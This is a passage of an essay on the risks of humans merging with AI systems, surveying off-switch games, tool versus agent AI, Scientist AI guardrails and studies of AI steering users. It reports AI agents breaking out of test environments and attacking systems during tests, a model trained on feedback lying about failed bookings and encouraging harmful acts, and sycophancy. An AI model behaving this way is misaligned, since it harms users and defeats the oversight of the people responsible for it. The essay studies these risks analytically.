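An assistant whose only goal is to benefit her will stop asking if she is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. Under their formula, a woman who wrongly refuses the good job 27% of the time would accept the bad one only 12% of the time, and asking her would still be worth about 5.4.

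One example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch, since it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't tell when something has gone wrong. This reasoning is sensible for toddlers, but a far more capable AI might come to see adults much the same way.

Long acquaintance also pushes in that direction. Suppose that after years together the assistant is 98% sure, rather than 80% sure, that a job like this would suit her. Accepting at once is now worth 9.4 on average, while asking her is worth about 8.8 if she judges correctly 90% of the time, so the assistant accepts without asking. She has lost her say even though her judgement is as good as before. If the assistant's confidence is justified, she gains slightly on average, at least if she doesn't value having a say for its own sake. If the true chance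 is still 80%, she gets 4 on average instead of the 6.8 she would get if the assistant asked her.

The close union that Musk recommends could make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the robot learns what the human wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A device that read her brain would be such a source. The data that Long hopes would help align an AI might therefore also give it less reason to defer to her.

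Developers can't solve this by making an assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant that uncertain would be useless. It might ask about every email, for example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also find that keeping a system willing to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, and an AI partner for someone's whole life would have a great many.

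### How evolution has joined separate organisms

In one biological case, organisms merged first and developed common interests later. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes that had lived and reproduced separately. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether the growing dependence between people and AI could have a similar result.

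Once one microbe was inside the other, the two replicated as one, so natural selection acted on the pair (Rainey 2023). This gave them shared interests. Suppose a behaviour raises one partner's reproductive success by 3 units and lowers the other's by 5. If the first partner can leave for a new host, the behaviour may spread. If the two can only reproduce together, the pair is worse off by 2, and selection works against the behaviour. Over many generations, the surviving pairs are those whose members don't exploit each other much.

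Merging can produce alignment between partners when they reproduce together and the bad pairs die out. Today's AI systems don't meet those conditions. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes large language models as systems that persist and improve through retraining, without reproducing. If an assistant ruins one of its users, the same model keeps serving millions of others. Its successor depends on the developer's decisions, not on whether the user has children.

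Rainey describes two ways this could change. AI systems might begin to reproduce and evolve independently, and then form partnerships with people. The partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheating or let each side choose a better partner, as many biological partnerships do. Alternatively, parents might pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this would only require copying the algorithms in the parents' devices to their children's devices. An assistant that harmed its family's chances of having descendants would then tend to die out with the family.

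Neither would help someone deciding whether to merge today. Selection needs many generations, and she might be in one of the pairs that fail. Selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what she wants. For example, if families passed on their assistants, an assistant that talked a woman into having five children when she wanted one could spread widely.

Shared interests don't guarantee equal standing either. The mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them. His example of companies seems more immediate. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar firm. Competition would then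 favour the best combinations of AI and business, and any particular employee could be replaced.

Rainey also discusses cancers that spread from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. Each began as cells in one animal's body and became a separate lineage that harms its hosts. The first facial tumour was part of the devil it grew in, but something that comes from a person's body, or from humanity's writings, doesn't necessarily share the interests of its source.

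Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes a more hopeful view of symbiosis. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats the joining of simpler living things into larger ones as a main source of complexity in evolution, and sees the relationship between people and AI as a continuation of it. His view usefully challenges the idea that a more capable newcomer must wipe out what was there before. Mitochondria, for example, survive in nearly all complex cells. But most people want the human part to keep control as well as survive, and the history of mitochondria gives more reason to hope for survival than for control.

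Someone could reply that people, unlike microbes, can choose the terms of their partnerships. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome depends on whether societies guide the integration of AI towards cooperation. That is a reason for hope, but it depends on people deliberately aligning AI rather than on the effects of merging with it.

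### Whether an aligned AI would be enough

Even if alignment has to come first, it might not make merging safe. Like the click-maximising recommender, an AI can be aligned with its developer but not with its user. *The Off-Switch Game* includes a designer who builds the robot and a customer who uses it, and assumes that the designer wants the robot to serve the customer. If the robot serves the designer instead, all the results still hold, but with the designer in control. Such an assistant would wait for the company's approval when it was unsure what the company wanted. It would consider the user's objections only as evidence about the company's interests, such as a sign that she might cancel her subscription.

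*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the framework to several humans and notes that an impossibility theorem applies to the general case. Even with only the company and the user, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. If an action benefits the company by 5 and harms the user by 4, an assistant that weighs them equally will do it, but one that counts the user's losses double won't. The assistant can't learn which weighting is right from either party's behaviour.

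An AI that serves only its user still has to deal with changes in what she wants. In an assistance game her values, *θ*, are fixed from the start, but Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model has a separate reward function for each set of values she might come to have, so an event that is good by her values in January can be bad by her values in June.

This weakens the protection that the off switch gave her. Suppose the assistant with the job offer is scored by how much she values the job once she has it. Asking her is worth 8, as before. But suppose it can first persuade her to want whatever job it proposes, which lowers its score by 1 point. She then always says yes and values the result at 10, so persuading her is worth 9. The assistant has left the switch alone and she is free to press it at any time, but she now decides whether to press it using values the assistant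 changed, and by those values it has served her perfectly.

An AI may also gain options that its user can't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might serve us. The humans must do what the ants would want, as judged by the ants' own concepts. In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters but never study disease, so they can do nothing when an epidemic comes. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of an anteater farm.

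Restricting the humans to actions that ants can recognise prevents some of these disasters but rules out a cure for a deadly fungus. In Conitzer's last story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, including whether they would like to travel near the speed of light. Conitzer links this story to AI that is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them from behaviour, as in an assistance game. He doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different from real ants.

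Conitzer's argument applies only to an AI as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants. If AI ends up somewhat smarter than the best human experts, people could still follow its explanations with effort and give it useful instructions. He doubts that AI would stop there, but he doesn't prove that it wouldn't.

He also sets aside the possibility that people become cyborgs, which leaves advocates of merging with a reply. The ants' concepts are too limited, but a merger might extend a person's concepts so that she could judge options that are beyond her now. This is a better argument for merging than the claim that an AI would share her aims because it was part of her.

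But the AI would be extending her concepts, and she couldn't check the new ones beforehand. Children are in this position with adults, who teach them ideas they can't yet assess. It usually goes well because most parents and teachers want what is good for the child. A person who let an AI enlarge her mind would need it to care about her in a similar way before it started, so even this argument for merging depends on alignment.

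### Whether merging can be safe without alignment

Some systems are safe to rely on even though nobody has aligned them with their users. A spelling checker might favour its maker's product names, but its user can see each suggestion and reject it. She doesn't need to know its goals, because it can't override her decision. The precondition claim excludes this case because it covers only AI that is more capable than the person, but it doesn't specify how much more capable the AI has to be, or at what.

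niplav's phrase "or not a maximizer" makes another exception, for a system that is content with a good enough plan and so needn't touch the user's veto. A system with no goals at all would be safer still from this particular danger, if anyone could build one and keep it that way.

An AI with its own goals might also happen to be good for someone, just as a diner can get a good meal from a waiter who wants a tip. As long as an assistant's developer earns more when users do well, those users may benefit for years from a system that doesn't care about them. So it is too strong to say that merging is good for a person only if the AI is aligned with her. But without alignment, she has no reason to expect the benefits to continue when the developer's interests change, and by then she may find it hard to leave.

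The law could supply such a reason. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance may have no affection for the child, but he owes her a duty of loyalty, and a court can make him repay what he takes. Legislators could place a similar duty on companies that sell AI partners. Suppose that steering a user earns a company 3 and the penalty is 20. If regulators catch one case in five, the expected penalty is 4, so steering loses money. If the AI steers so subtly that they catch only one case in ten, the expected penalty falls to 2 and steering becomes profitable. Regulators could raise the penalty, but they would still have to recognise steering to impose it.

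A duty of this kind would fall on the company, since a court can't fine the AI. It might work well against commercial goals but would do less about goals that are by-products of training, because a company can be entirely loyal to its customers and still sell them a system whose goals it has misunderstood. The threat of a penalty would give the company a reason to look for such goals before selling the system, but it would still need a way to find them.

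## Whether the AI partner can be kept free of goals

Nobody would need to align an AI that had no goals. Connecting a person to one would be like giving Otto a much better notebook, and the continuity argument could still treat AI as the next tool in a long series. Several researchers have proposed AI of roughly this kind, some because they share the fear behind the objection. Each proposal leaves out of the AI something that a person then has to supply.

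### Extenders that can't work alone

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside the head that improves a person's thinking while she is coupled to it, and whose whole benefit disappears when she loses it. If her own ability has weakened in the meantime, she may end up worse off than before she used it.

A translator, for example, can use a program in three ways. She can send it a novel and get back a finished version, which is outsourcing. She can study that version and learn its better turns of phrase, so that she no longer needs the program for those. Or she can work with the program as she goes, leaving it the easy passages, keeping the ones she expects it to get wrong, and correcting its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count only the third as extension, and they think the pair can then translate much better than either could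 alone.

They call the program's lack of autonomy "crucial", because an autonomous program would be the user's collaborator rather than an extension of her. So they leave out the ability to take on a task and complete it alone. The user supplies the task and judges whether the program has done it properly.

But an AI can lack autonomy and still have a goal. A recommender does nothing until someone opens the app, yet it selects posts to get clicks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect extenders to learn about their users and adapt to them. For example, an extender might notice that a woman tends to use a certain word just before she makes a good argument, and suggest that word to prompt more good arguments. She may welcome this if she wants to argue better, but a developer could use the same technique to get her to post more often. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that extenders which search for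 the intervention that most raises some measure of enhancement could degenerate into surveillance and manipulation.

A company can also keep a person in the pair as a formality. If the law forbids autonomous systems in some job, it may still allow a human who uses the same system and approves whatever it proposes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call such people extended "zombies". The system doesn't officially count as autonomous, even though the person contributes very little.

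### Steering a language model by hand

In 2023, some AI safety researchers proposed a more thorough method called cyborgism. It uses a base model, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. A base model can continue a physics lecture or a love letter without aiming to teach physics or win someone's love. Cyborgism skips the usual next step of training the model as an assistant, which would make it more reliable but also more goal-directed.

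Without a human to direct it, the model can produce a brilliant paragraph but then tends to drift off the subject, because nothing keeps the text heading towards a conclusion. In a program called Loom, a human supplies that direction by choosing among several possible continuations of a text. Loom then generates several continuations of the one she picks, and she can also go back and try another branch. If Loom offers eight continuations each time, 20 choices pick out one text from 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. She can therefore decide much of what the text says without typing a word.

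This is the best case for a goal-free partner, because the model contributes a lot of thinking and the purposes are hers. But she can choose only from the continuations the model produces, and although the model has no aims, the characters it writes do. If a story calls for a con man, the model will write what a con man would say, and she will read it. One of the method's pioneers found that seeing many continuations at once helped, because a character is less convincing when the next branch has him saying the opposite.

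The same pioneer admitted that GPT-3, the model they had used, had not directly helped much with AI safety research. They had mainly learned from it how language models behave. Later models are far more capable, but most people use them as assistants or agents rather than as base models.

Her choices are also excellent training data. After a year she will have recorded thousands of decisions about which branch to follow, and a developer could train a model to make such decisions for her. That would save her a lot of time, but the AI would then be setting the direction again. "Cyborgism" predicts that this will be a constant temptation.

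### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system designed from the start to have no goals. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, helped invent the methods behind current AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea.

They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design removes goal-directedness and, as a precaution, nearly all the affordances.

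The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions, and its only output is the probability of an answer *Y*, given the question and its context *X*. The system also treats what people write as evidence about the world and doesn't try to imitate it. If people have written a thousand web pages claiming that a diet works, the theories have to explain why they wrote them, and one possible reason is that they were selling the diet.

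Bengio and colleagues define precisely what it means for such a system to lack goals. Suppose that 30% of scans with a certain shadow turn out to show a tumour. A program trained in the ordinary way to predict tumours does best by reporting 30%. If its developers count tumour cases twice as heavily, it does best by reporting 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. On their account, only the second program has a preference. A hospital might well want the second program, since missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. With a Scientist AI, the doctor would get the 30% figure and weigh the two errors herself.

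The user supplies the question, the values and the decision. If training reached its ideal end, each question would have exactly one correct output, and the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the user. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training would only approximate this.

Even a plain prediction can affect the outcome. If an AI announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This resembles Farquhar and colleagues' method of ignoring any gain that comes through changing the user. It has a similar drawback, because a depositor wants to know what will happen to the real bank, whose other customers have also read the forecast.

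The more serious problem is that a user can turn a Scientist AI into an agent. She asks it what someone with a certain goal would do next, has another program do it, reports the result and asks again. She might do this simply to avoid booking her own train tickets. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out this problem and say it could happen inadvertently.

Their remedy is to use a second copy of the AI as a guardrail that blocks any answer whose probability of causing harm is above some limit. They would also use guardrails to check the actions of ordinary AI agents, and they plan to build one of these first by adapting an existing model. Somebody would have to decide what counts as harm, and the limit would have to be strict. If a guardrail allows actions with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 500 such actions whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes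 serious harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Scientist AI was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues described it. They say technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and they also ask for laws and treaties. I think they are right, because the plan shows how to build an AI without goals but can't stop people from adding them.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. She can take it or ignore it, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by working out which action would score highest. The tool then explains that action to the user, while the agent carries it out.

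Karnofsky meant this to be reassuring, since programmers can choose which version of the last step to write. But it also means that turning a tool into an agent may take very little work.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep doing so. One reason is economic. People would rather be driven to their destination than be given directions and have to drive themselves. Gwern and niplav also both expect the human to become the slow part of the process as the AI improves. Suppose an assistant takes 10 seconds to prepare an answer and its user takes 90 seconds to check it. Making the assistant instant would save only 10% of the time, but dropping the check would save 90%. Some users will drop it, and in a competitive business the others may have to follow.

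The other reason is that agents may become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a reaction starts, to the nearest degree. A program that learns from randomly chosen temperatures will need about 1,000 experiments. A program that chooses each temperature can start at 500, see whether the reaction occurs, and halve the range each time, so it needs about 10. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after practising against itself.

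Gwern adds a short proof that an agent never has to do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. So if it can learn when other actions help, it can take them in those cases and do better than the tool, and do as well as the tool in the rest.

The economic argument seems to me much stronger than the argument about intelligence. Gwern counts nearly every choice a program makes as agency, including which part of a picture to examine more closely. The chemist's program makes choices, but those choices don't give it goals about what the chemist believes or does. Bengio and colleagues also think a Scientist AI could design good experiments from its probabilities, without the trial-and-error training that produces agents. And a language model gets much of its ability from predicting existing text, before anyone trains it to act. So a very intelligent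 AI might not need goals that concern people, but a company could still make more money by giving it such goals.

Gwern lists a contrary argument by the engineer Eric Drexler, who held in 2019 that narrow tools would prevail economically over agents. That may be true of translation or reading scans. It is less likely for a partner meant to help with a person's whole life, since much of what she wants is to avoid dealing with things herself.

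*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can become an agent. Suppose a woman in debt asks a tool AI for the best realistic plan to sort out her finances. The AI is one of the most useful resources she has, so the best plan may be to give it access to her accounts and let it manage them. The AI needs no ambition to recommend this, because it is the correct answer to her question. If she follows the advice, the AI becomes an agent.

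A system that remains a tool can still affect the world through the people who use it. Gwern notes that drivers who follow Google Maps alter the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Few drivers ignore the app's directions, although they are free to.

### What agents can do that tools can't

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) explain why it is hard to keep the benefits of agency without the risks. They describe agency as a bundle of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning, learning from mistakes and working without supervision. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty has several of these capacities to a small degree.

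An agent is useful because its user doesn't have to specify every step. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the taxi works out the smaller goals along the way, such as making a turn or slowing down. Chai and Railton say that, for now, people set most of the final goals of AI systems, and the systems set the sub-goals.

A system that can form sub-goals nobody listed may form bad ones. Chai and Railton mention agents that protect themselves against human intervention, deceive whoever is monitoring them, or quietly divert resources to themselves, in each case because it helps with the task. A developer can forbid the bad sub-goals she thinks of, but she can't list all the acceptable ones, which is why she needs an agent.

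An agent also learns by acting, because trying something shows it whether it was wrong. Chai and Railton agree with Gwern on this, and they expect agency to become more central to AI research. They still want AI agents to be safe, and would have them learn ethical principles, partly through experience, much as children do. They reject the idea that an AI should simply obey whoever controls it, because that person may be malicious.

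Their remedy has an awkward consequence for the continuity argument. Suppose a man tells his assistant to empty his elderly mother's bank account, and it refuses. It is pursuing an outcome he doesn't currently want, so it has a goal of its own, and most people would be glad that it did. A notebook doesn't need such goals because it can't act, but an AI that could act and had none would help its user commit any crime. So we may not want an AI partner to be entirely free of goals, even if we could build one.

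### What OpenAI says it is building

Companies also like to describe AI as a tool. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the merge, finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier prediction that entire classes of jobs would go away.

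It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aim. OpenAI was founded to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hernández-Orallo and Vold's extenders, by contrast, help people because they are not autonomous. OpenAI also sells Codex, an agent that writes and tests software and can work on a task for long stretches without help.

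Altman could reply that Codex is a tool for the programmer who gives it instructions, and it does let her do much more. But if she used to have three assistants and now has Codex instead, it has also replaced them. The important point for this debate is that Codex chooses its own means to an end. It does so because that is what customers pay for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, argues that companies across the industry make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

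### Whether current systems have preferences

The agents on sale in 2026 have goals in the weak, behavioural sense that they change their plans when their actions would have different effects. It is less clear whether they have goals of their own or only the temporary ones their users give them.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals in *Utility Engineering*. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, asked again and again which the model preferred, and checked whether the answers fitted together. They assumed that a model assigns each outcome an average value μ, with some random variation σ. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

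Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1.0 and *y* of 0.4, and each varies by 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 80% of the time.

Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring a holiday to a car, a car to a piano, and a piano to a holiday, less than 1% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this, so if the preference is real, it is a by-product of training.

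There is good reason to doubt that it is one, because the models had to choose. Someone who thinks all lives are equally valuable, but has to choose between them every time, will show a "preference" as soon as anything influences her answer, such as the wording or the order of the options. With enough repetitions, a slight bias can look like a firm exchange rate.

Consistent answers also don't amount to a goal. A well-edited encyclopedia would be consistent about which wars were worse, but it pursues nothing. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that the models' free-form answers also tended to favour the outcomes they had rated highly, though this is still evidence only about the models' answers. To show that GPT-4o has the goal its answers suggest, we would have to find it acting to bring about those outcomes when nobody had asked about them. So *Utility Engineering*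 gives some evidence that training can produce stable leanings that nobody chose, but little evidence that current systems pursue them.

### Lasting goals or too much zeal

Agents' actions provide more direct evidence. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

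One reading is that training has given these systems lasting goals that carry over from one task to the next. The other is that they pursue whatever task they have too far, but would drop it if given a different one. An earlier case in *Aren't AIs just tools?* fits the second reading well. OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. It wasn't supposed to leave that environment, but did so to complete the task it had been given.

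METR's account of the motive also seems to favour excessive zeal. An agent that wants to do well on a test has an obvious reason to find out how the test is scored, even if it wants nothing else. But the account is also compatible with a lasting goal. Developers train agents by repeatedly rewarding high scores on a wide variety of tasks. An agent might learn from this to do each task well, or it might learn to find out what earns a high score and pursue that, whatever the task. The second would be a goal of the agent's own, and during a test the agent would behave much the same in either case.

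An experiment could help to separate the two explanations. Researchers could give an agent a task, tell it that nobody will score the result, and see whether it still looks for a scorer. If it stops, it was probably too keen on its assignment. If it keeps looking across many unrelated tasks, a lasting goal becomes more likely. The agent would have to believe the researchers, though, and Chai and Railton note that existing models have sometimes given misleading answers that helped them pass tests.

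On the present evidence, I think zeal is the more likely explanation in most of these cases. It requires fewer assumptions, and it fits how closely the agents' behaviour was tied to the tests they were taking. I'm not very confident, because the two explanations predict such similar behaviour in the situations studied so far.

The objection from goals doesn't require the AI to have lasting goals. A developer's sales target is enough, as is a sub-goal that the user would have rejected if she had known about it. Lasting goals matter more for the drastic claim that AI could displace people against everyone's wishes, because a system that stops pursuing its goals when its task ends is unlikely to spend years working towards that.

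An AI partner's task, however, may never end. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to get her fit for a race in June, and it starts turning down dinner invitations on her behalf. It isn't trying to keep her friends away, and it will stop in June. But if she had asked it to keep her healthy, the task would have no end date. The assistant could go on turning down invitations for the rest of her life, and her friends would find it hard to tell this from a lasting goal of keeping them away.

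## Whether coupled AI systems steer the people who use them

No study has followed people and their AI assistants for close to a lifetime. Most experiments on AI influence last a few minutes and compare people who used a slanted system with people who didn't. They can show that a system changed what people believed or did, but whether the change counts as steering depends on whose aim, if anyone's, it served.

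When an AI system steers its users, the aim may come from the developer's design, from the reward the system is trained to maximize, or from the system itself, if it keeps pursuing something that neither its instructions nor its rewards call for. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns design and training.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on the language model GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. People could accept a suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for a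 new one.

Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains part of this, since the effect was largest among the people who finished fastest. But people who spent four to six minutes writing also shifted toward their assistant's view. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

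Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants had small effects, about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable one and *d* = 0.19 for the critical one), but these came from a single task that took about six minutes.

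Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose own views matched it thought the suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those whose views conflicted with it.

The experiment had two weaknesses. Nobody used a neutral assistant, so some of the effect might come from having an assistant at all, though that wouldn't explain why the two assistants pushed opinion in opposite directions. The researchers also asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant might already have influenced their answers.

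Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others dealt with the second weakness in a later study, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. So the information in the suggestions doesn't seem to explain the whole shift.

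In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, who weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while those without one didn't move.

The researchers told some people about the bias before they started and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected it to help. This is a problem for Clark's cognitive hygiene, which depends on people trusting a resource less once they know what is wrong with it.

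About 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, and their views shifted too. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from others to begin with. Still, it suggests that users can't protect themselves just by declining suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, now asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. He can then at least compare those notes with what he thinks later.

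AI can influence people when they search as well as when they write. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw search results on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the view the summary stressed. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page.

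The researchers chose the slant in all of these experiments, so the results are evidence of deliberate steering. They also show how easy such steering is, since a company could do the same with a few hidden sentences. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether the new opinions persist, or whether years with the same assistant would have a larger effect than an afternoon.

An AI can also influence people when nobody has an aim. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether arrays of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased toward "more sad". They changed their minds about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. This influence was not steering, because nobody gained from people seeing the faces as sadder.

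### What an AI learns when users reward it

A developer who wants to please users might train an AI on their ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an AI could learn from this. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations with a thumbs up and away from the rest, and repeated the process.

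Within a few rounds, the model had learned to behave badly. As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant, it got a thumbs down from users when it reported that a booking had failed, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When asked about politics, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

The researchers had made all of these users easy to exploit, which is unrealistic. So they tested the therapy chatbot with only 2% of users exploitable. The model learned to recognise the exploitable users from clues about their character and gave harmful advice only to them.

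Suppose, as a simplified example, that 980 of a model's 1,000 users reward good advice and the other 20 reward encouragement. The model earns 980 points if it gives everyone good advice and 20 if it encourages everyone. It earns all 1,000 if it gives each user what that user rewards, but 20 of those points come from users whom the encouragement harms.

Such a model is also hard to detect. A tester who tried it on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing all the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues found that the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

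They tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings, but when the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This served the same purpose and was harder for the filter to detect.

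In the earlier ten-week example, the assistant had to plan further ahead, losing points for two weeks in order to gain more later. Williams and colleagues tested a two-turn version in which a user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user did it, he enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. They admit that the set-up was unrealistic. When they trained over as many as ten steps, the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses people already have, but provides much less evidence about whether it would learn to create new ones over months.

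The larger gap is that there were no real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from a team running a real chatbot, has since described how users rate its responses. They often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so a system trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, so a system would learn to give long answers instead of finding out what they wanted.

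After an experiment failed, the team decided that user ratings were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, but kept them as one of several scores for ranking possible answers. So *CharacterFlywheel* supports the claim that real users' approval is a misleading signal, though it doesn't report anything as extreme as the simulated therapist. It also shows that developers can notice the problem and limit it, at least when the harm is as visible as flattery.

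### Flattery and the wish to come back

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how much existing models flatter and how that affects people. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

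They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering or a critical reply from an AI. In the second, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had adjusted the chatbot either to flatter or not to.

| Difference made by flattery, on a seven-point scale | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
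|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller with real quarrels, but eight rounds of conversation still made a difference. Smaller effects are what one would expect, since people know more about their own lives than a chatbot does. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, which may partly explain its effect.

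People rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. A user who judges an assistant by how good its advice seems would therefore tend to keep the worse adviser, as the woman with the one-sided news assistant did.

Both groups talked to or read an AI, so the study compares a flattering AI with one that didn't flatter, and doesn't show how either group would have felt after talking to nobody. Some of the difference could come from the critical AI making people more humble. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do, and didn't check whether they later apologised or used the AI again. "Dependence" is therefore too strong a word for the finding that people said they wanted to use it again.

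Cheng and colleagues didn't train any models on these preferences, but their results are consistent with flattery coming from the training signal. If people prefer to hear that they were right, training on their preferences will reward models for telling them so. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want anyone to stay angry with a friend. But the developer earns more when people return, so it has less reason to look for the problem.

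### What happens in ordinary conversations

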